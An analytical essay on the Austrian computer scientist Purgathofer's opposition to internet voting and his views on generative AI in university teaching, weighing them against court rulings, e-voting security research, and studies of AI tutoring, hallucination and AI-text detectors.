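In May 2009 Austria held its first binding vote over the internet, for the national students' union. The ministry of science wanted online voting to complement the paper ballot and, according to Krimmer, Ehringfeld and Traxl (2010) in *The use of E-voting in the austrian federation of students elections 2009*, to create new opportunities to vote. A professor in Purgathofer's faculty advised the ministry, while the informatics students' representatives opposed the plan in fsinf's *Statement on e-voting* (2009). Purgathofer had supervised Barbara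 Ondrisek's doctoral thesis on the subject, *Sicherheit elektronischer Wahlen* (2008), which proposed a way to assess and improve the security of voting systems. Its conclusions were critical, though Purgathofer did not necessarily share them.

In November 2008 the youth radio station FM4 interviewed Purgathofer for a report, which survives in a blog post, *e-voting review on FM4* (2008). The post is in rough machine-translated English, so his exact words are uncertain. He said there were many ways to manipulate an internet vote. He granted that few people would bother to rig a student election, but he suspected that the trial served as "a desensitization to the problems of e-voting", after which national elections could follow. He apparently also said that the money could raise turnout just as well if the organisers paid people a bonus for voting.

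His suspicion had some basis. Grazer Stadtblatt's *Angriff auf Demokratie* (2009), an article in a Communist Party newspaper that opposed the plan, reported that the interior ministry official in charge of elections wanted online voting in parliamentary elections before 2020 and needed a trial run soon. It also summarised Purgathofer's arguments on papierwahl.at, a campaign website for paper voting, that nobody can ever rule out software errors and that e-voting systems are open to manipulation.

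Those two points alone don't justify strict opposition, since people also make errors and cheat with paper ballots. The stronger argument is that online voting makes errors and cheating harder for ordinary people to notice. At a polling station, observers from rival parties need no expertise to see that the box is empty in the morning, that each voter puts in one envelope, and that the officials count each ballot for the right candidate. With online voting, the same observers see only a screen and have to take an expert's word that the program behind it works. The political scientist Peter Filzmaier argued in the Graz newspaper that the most important thing about an election is that people trust the result, and that e-voting would undermine this because only experts could check it. There is no record of Purgathofer putting it this way, though it fits what he said.

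Secrecy makes the problem harder because a bank customer can find a wrong transfer on a statement, but a voting system must not keep a record of who voted for whom. Voting at home also lets a relative look over the voter's shoulder. However, fsinf acknowledged that this objection applies equally to postal voting, which Austria had introduced in 2007.

Two constitutional courts also gave weight to whether electronic voting can be checked. In March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled, in a case about voting machines in polling stations, that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. In December 2011 Austria's Constitutional Court, the VfGH, ruled on the student election after two student groups had challenged the result at the University of Linz. It struck down the e-voting rules because they were not precise enough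 about how the election commission could check that the system was working. The court found that these rules broke the law on student elections, but it did not ban e-voting as such.

Supporters of e-voting have a good reply in end-to-end verification. *Elektronischer versus brieflicher Stimmkanal im Vergleich*, a Swiss article that compares online with postal voting, calls it the "holy grail" of security. It allows checks that a vote was cast as intended, recorded as cast and counted as recorded. In one common design, the voter's computer encrypts the vote, and the voter compares a code on the screen with one received by post. If they match, the computer has not changed the vote. The encrypted vote then goes onto a list where the voter can confirm that it arrived. Some encryption methods let officials add up the votes without decrypting each one. If three encrypted votes for a candidate contain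 1, 0 and 1, the officials decrypt only the total, 2, and publish a mathematical proof that they did so correctly.

A postal voter gets nothing like this and has to trust the post office and the people who open the envelopes. The Swiss article concludes that verified online votes are more traceable than postal votes can ever be. It adds that the proof holds only under certain assumptions and that it may be hard in practice to get a manipulated online vote annulled.

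People still disagree about whether voters without technical training can rely on a proof they cannot follow. Supporters can argue that hardly anyone watches a paper count in person either, and that anyone may hire an independent expert to check the published proof. But sceptics can watch a paper count themselves, whereas they would have to trust an expert to check the proof. In early 2019, the Swiss authorities invited outsiders to attack a new e-voting system. Researchers found, among other flaws, that an insider could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed the check. The government then decided against offering e-voting in that October's elections, as Wiener Zeitung's *Digitale Republik* (2019) reported. Supporters can fairly say that the public test worked, and some cantons resumed online voting in 2023 with a revised system. Still, it took specialists to find this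 flaw, and voters would not have noticed it by comparing codes.

Purgathofer's position is therefore defensible for parliamentary elections, although "strict" opposition is harder to maintain against systems that also keep a paper record. Ruhr University Bochum's *Voting online without a uneasy feeling* describes one such system, which a group there designed to allow paper recounts of online votes.

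"To offset" his opposition to e-voting, he writes, he joined the search for "other, more interesting forms of online participation" and gave a short talk at an event on the subject organised by Vienna's business agency and a communications firm. He does not say which forms he had in mind. *Positionspapier zum Thema „E-Voting“* (Grassberger, Klausner and colleagues, 2017), from the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, mentions a citizens' initiative with 106,067 signatures and a European consultation with more than 500,000 supporters. Tools like these avoid the hardest problem of e-voting, because people sign petitions under their own names and anyone with doubts can contact them. A software error in a petition also does not put the wrong party in government.

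The manifesto's principles leave e-voting open, and people who want technology to serve democracy can disagree about it. Supporters could cite the demand for inclusion on behalf of citizens abroad or people who cannot easily get to a polling station, while opponents could cite democracy and the manifesto's complaint about choices that software hides from the people they affect. Purgathofer does not connect his opposition to either of these arguments, and he took his position more than ten years before the manifesto.

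## Purgathofer on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, became a practical problem for Purgathofer as a teacher when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the Austrian winter semester. Students could now have a program do much of their written coursework. Purgathofer's fullest comments on record are in a set of slides on ChatGPT in university teaching, apparently from 2023. He also discussed AI in a long podcast interview in May 2024 and gave a talk on it in November 2024.

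### The ChatGPT slides

The slides include one example of ChatGPT inventing facts about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and another of it failing a puzzle about what a pronoun refers to.

The best-known puzzles of this kind go back to the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, councillors refuse protesters a permit because "they" fear violence, so "they" means the councillors. If "fear" is changed to "advocate", "they" means the protesters. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are.

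The Wittgenstein example shows a different weakness. The first ChatGPT wrote by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, without looking anything up. This process usually gets facts right when many books repeat them, but it can produce plausible but false statements about obscure details in the same confident tone.

The slides also describe a finished assignment as a poor stand-in for the thinking that went into it. Teachers want students to learn to weigh evidence and build an argument, but they can't watch this happen, so they grade the essay. That worked tolerably well as long as it was hard to write a decent essay without thinking. Purgathofer's own introductory course was vulnerable because most of the grade came from written exercises and reviews.

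Purgathofer also lists benefits, including accessibility and a tutor with endless patience. A student who reads slowly or works in a second language can ask for a simpler version of a text, and a beginner can ask the same question five times without annoying anyone. Some lines in the slides are quotations from other people.

The Digital Humanism Initiative took a similarly two-sided view in *ChatGPT* (March 2023). It described many useful applications alongside worrying consequences for open democratic societies, and welcomed the chance to explain to the public and politicians how such tools work. The initiative was concerned with democracy, whereas Purgathofer's slides are mostly about what a lecturer should do with a class.

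### How the examples of error have aged

Both failures have since been fixed, and the pronoun puzzle was weak evidence even in 2023. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2023) describes how language models had passed 90% on the standard collection of such puzzles by 2019. A lecturer can still find a failure to show in class when a system gets nine in ten right.

Current models can do far harder things. By September 2026 they had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s and is central to algebraic complexity theory, which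 studies how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs.

Chatbots still make mistakes about plain facts, however. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

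If the mistakes were spread evenly, a voter who asked five questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.86⁵). The mistakes probably cluster in certain chatbots and topics, which would make the average chance lower. The rate is still high for questions as simple as how to vote.

Systems that can settle famous problems still get this wrong because the two tasks have little in common. A proof follows from its premises, and a program can check each step. American voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so a chatbot can't work out the right deadline by reasoning alone. It has to find the current official page and notice that an older one is out of date.

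Developers also play a part in this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores better than one that says "I don't know" when unsure. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, which is worse than the zero points for abstaining.

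Purgathofer's warning about invented facts is therefore still a reason to check any particular fact that matters, though it no longer supports a general claim that these systems reason badly or know little. People may find it harder to keep checking than in 2023, because someone who has seen a chatbot be right fifty times in a row has little reason to check the next answer.

### Whether AI help harms learning

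Purgathofer's argument about coursework still holds when AI writes well. Teachers can recognise a bad chatbot's essays, but if the chatbot is good, they can't learn anything about the student from the essay. If his argument was right in 2023, it applies more widely now.

Researchers can also test part of it by letting students practise with AI and then taking the AI away. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher went over the topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help.

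One group practised with their books and notes. A second also had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version of the same model, which had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied it with the solutions and common mistakes.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. But in the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than pupils without AI, and they did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor's users did about as well as pupils without AI, so the hints had prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain.

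This comes close to demonstrating Purgathofer's point directly, since better work during practice went with less learning. Some of the harm may have come from bad explanations, though, because the ordinary chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, while the tutor had been given the solutions. A current model would seldom give bad explanations at this level. But many pupils simply asked for the answer, and a more accurate model would make that more tempting.

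*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear benefit. The study involved 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard, also in autumn 2023. In the first week, half the students studied a topic at home with an AI tutor, while the others covered it in class by solving problems in groups with help from instructors. The two halves swapped the following week for a new topic.

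The median test score before the lessons was 2.75. Afterwards it was 3.5 for the students in the class and 4.5 for those with the AI tutor, a gain more than twice as large. The students with the tutor also typically needed only 49 minutes, compared with an hour for the class. Here too, the instructors had written out full solutions for the tutor and told it to go one step at a time without giving everything away.

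The two experiments don't contradict each other. Kestin and colleagues didn't test an ordinary chatbot. They compared their tutor with a class, whereas Bastani and colleagues compared theirs with practising alone from books. Harvard students may also be more willing than most teenagers to work through hints. Both teams tested students soon after the lessons, so neither experiment shows what the students remembered months later.

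Purgathofer's patient tutor is therefore a real possibility, but patience isn't enough. An ordinary chatbot is also patient, and will give students as many answers as they ask for. The tutor that helped was one that withheld answers. OpenAI added a similar "study mode" to ChatGPT in July 2025, but students can turn it off, and those who most want a quick answer are the most likely to do so.

A thesis from Purgathofer's institute comes to a more cautious conclusion, though it is evidence of the debate around him, not of his own opinion. For *Higher education in the times of ChatGPT* (2024), Lackner interviewed teachers at TU Wien, surveyed teachers and students, and analysed how such systems work. Lackner found them good at summarising and personalising but warned of emotional manipulation, bias and misplaced trust, and concluded that universities should for now teach about ChatGPT but not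 with it. The Harvard result is a good reason to doubt the advice against teaching with it. But Lackner also stresses that the necessary changes cost a lot of money, and the Harvard tutor supports this, because it depended on instructors preparing every problem in advance.

### A rule for theses

Purgathofer's slides include a rule that students who use AI for their theses should document how they used it and how they checked its output.

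The second part is more demanding than the first. Students can easily write "I used ChatGPT to find literature", but to say how they checked the result, they would have to report that they had found each paper and read it. For code, they might list the tests they ran. Having to report these checks also gives students a reason to do them.

The rule relies on honesty, and AI-text detectors are a poor substitute. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors misclassified 61% of the essays as AI-generated. A university where many students write in a second language could not base accusations on results like these.

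As AI gets better, the rule's requirement to document its use matters more, because an examiner can no longer tell from the text who did the work. The requirement to check its output becomes harder to meet. In 2023 a competent student could catch most of ChatGPT's mistakes, but a student who asks a current model for something beyond their own ability may have no way to judge the answer. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if the student doesn't understand any of it. The thesis would then be reliable and satisfy the rule, but the student might have learned very little. An oral exam would reveal this better than any written declaration.

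The rule also has the same problem as the manifesto's rule on human decisions, since a person can sign for something without really looking at it.

### Hype

The title of Purgathofer's talk of 18 November 2024, *Künstliche »Intelligenz«* (2024), reflects his doubts about how people talk about AI. He put quotation marks around "intelligence" but not around "artificial", which suggests that he objects to the noun. He spoke to a general audience at the "fuTUre fit Convention", named after TU Wien's strategy process. CAIML, the university's centre for AI and machine learning, had listed a panel on generative AI for the same process a month earlier. TU Wien's repository holds no text of the talk, and the title alone is weak evidence of what he argued.

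In May 2024, Klaudia Zotzmann-Koch (2024) talked with Purgathofer for an hour and 43 minutes in *Gesellschaft und KI*, an episode of her podcast series on data protection. Their subjects included generative AI, legislation and lobbying, what people should learn at school, lies in crises, and what we as a society want in the first place, which is just as pressing a question if AI works very well.

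The Wiener Zeitung interviewed Werthner under a headline about whether AI was all just hype. According to TU Wien's undated notice *Prof. Werthner in Wiener Zeitung*, he explained why it is important to create technology in line with human needs and values, as the manifesto describes. Werthner thus treats AI as a case for the manifesto, but Purgathofer does not connect his criticism of AI to it anywhere on record. In the slides, Purgathofer starts from what the software does when a student or lecturer uses it.

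One complaint about AI hype, that people overestimate what AI can do, has held up poorly. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone, including most experts, had expected too little, although company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who used the failures of 2023 to predict that progress would soon stall was wrong. Purgathofer's slides can be read differently, since they also list benefits that only a fairly capable system could provide.

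The other complaint is about how companies and their admirers sell AI, and it can be right even when the technology works. *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026), an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, the magazine of a German association of socially critical computer scientists, includes an example. Sophia Robyn Merchant went to a developers' congress to try out AI programming tools, and someone asked her for a report. She wrote that her program more or less worked, but that she had "very little idea of what was actually happening" in its code. The people who had requested the report rejected it because it was not the success story they expected. The magazine's editor, Stefan Hügel, printed it and took the episode as a sign of how people manufacture hype.

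Purgathofer's point about coursework also applies to Merchant's experience, since she ended up with a finished program but little understanding of it. Better tools would probably have improved the program without necessarily helping her understand it.

Other Austrian writers have explicitly linked criticism of AI hype to Digital Humanism. Kirsch (2025), in *Don’t believe the Hype! Zehn Thesen zu KI und Digitalem Humanismus*, argues that AI is not the solution to every problem but can be part of a solution if people use it to improve the quality of life and make society fairer. The speed of progress since 2023 doesn't count against this claim, because it is about the purposes AI is used for.

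Purgathofer's known statements on generative AI end in 2024, before most of that progress. On 2 March 2026 he shared a video on Mastodon about digital products and services that keep getting worse, but his post doesn't mention AI.
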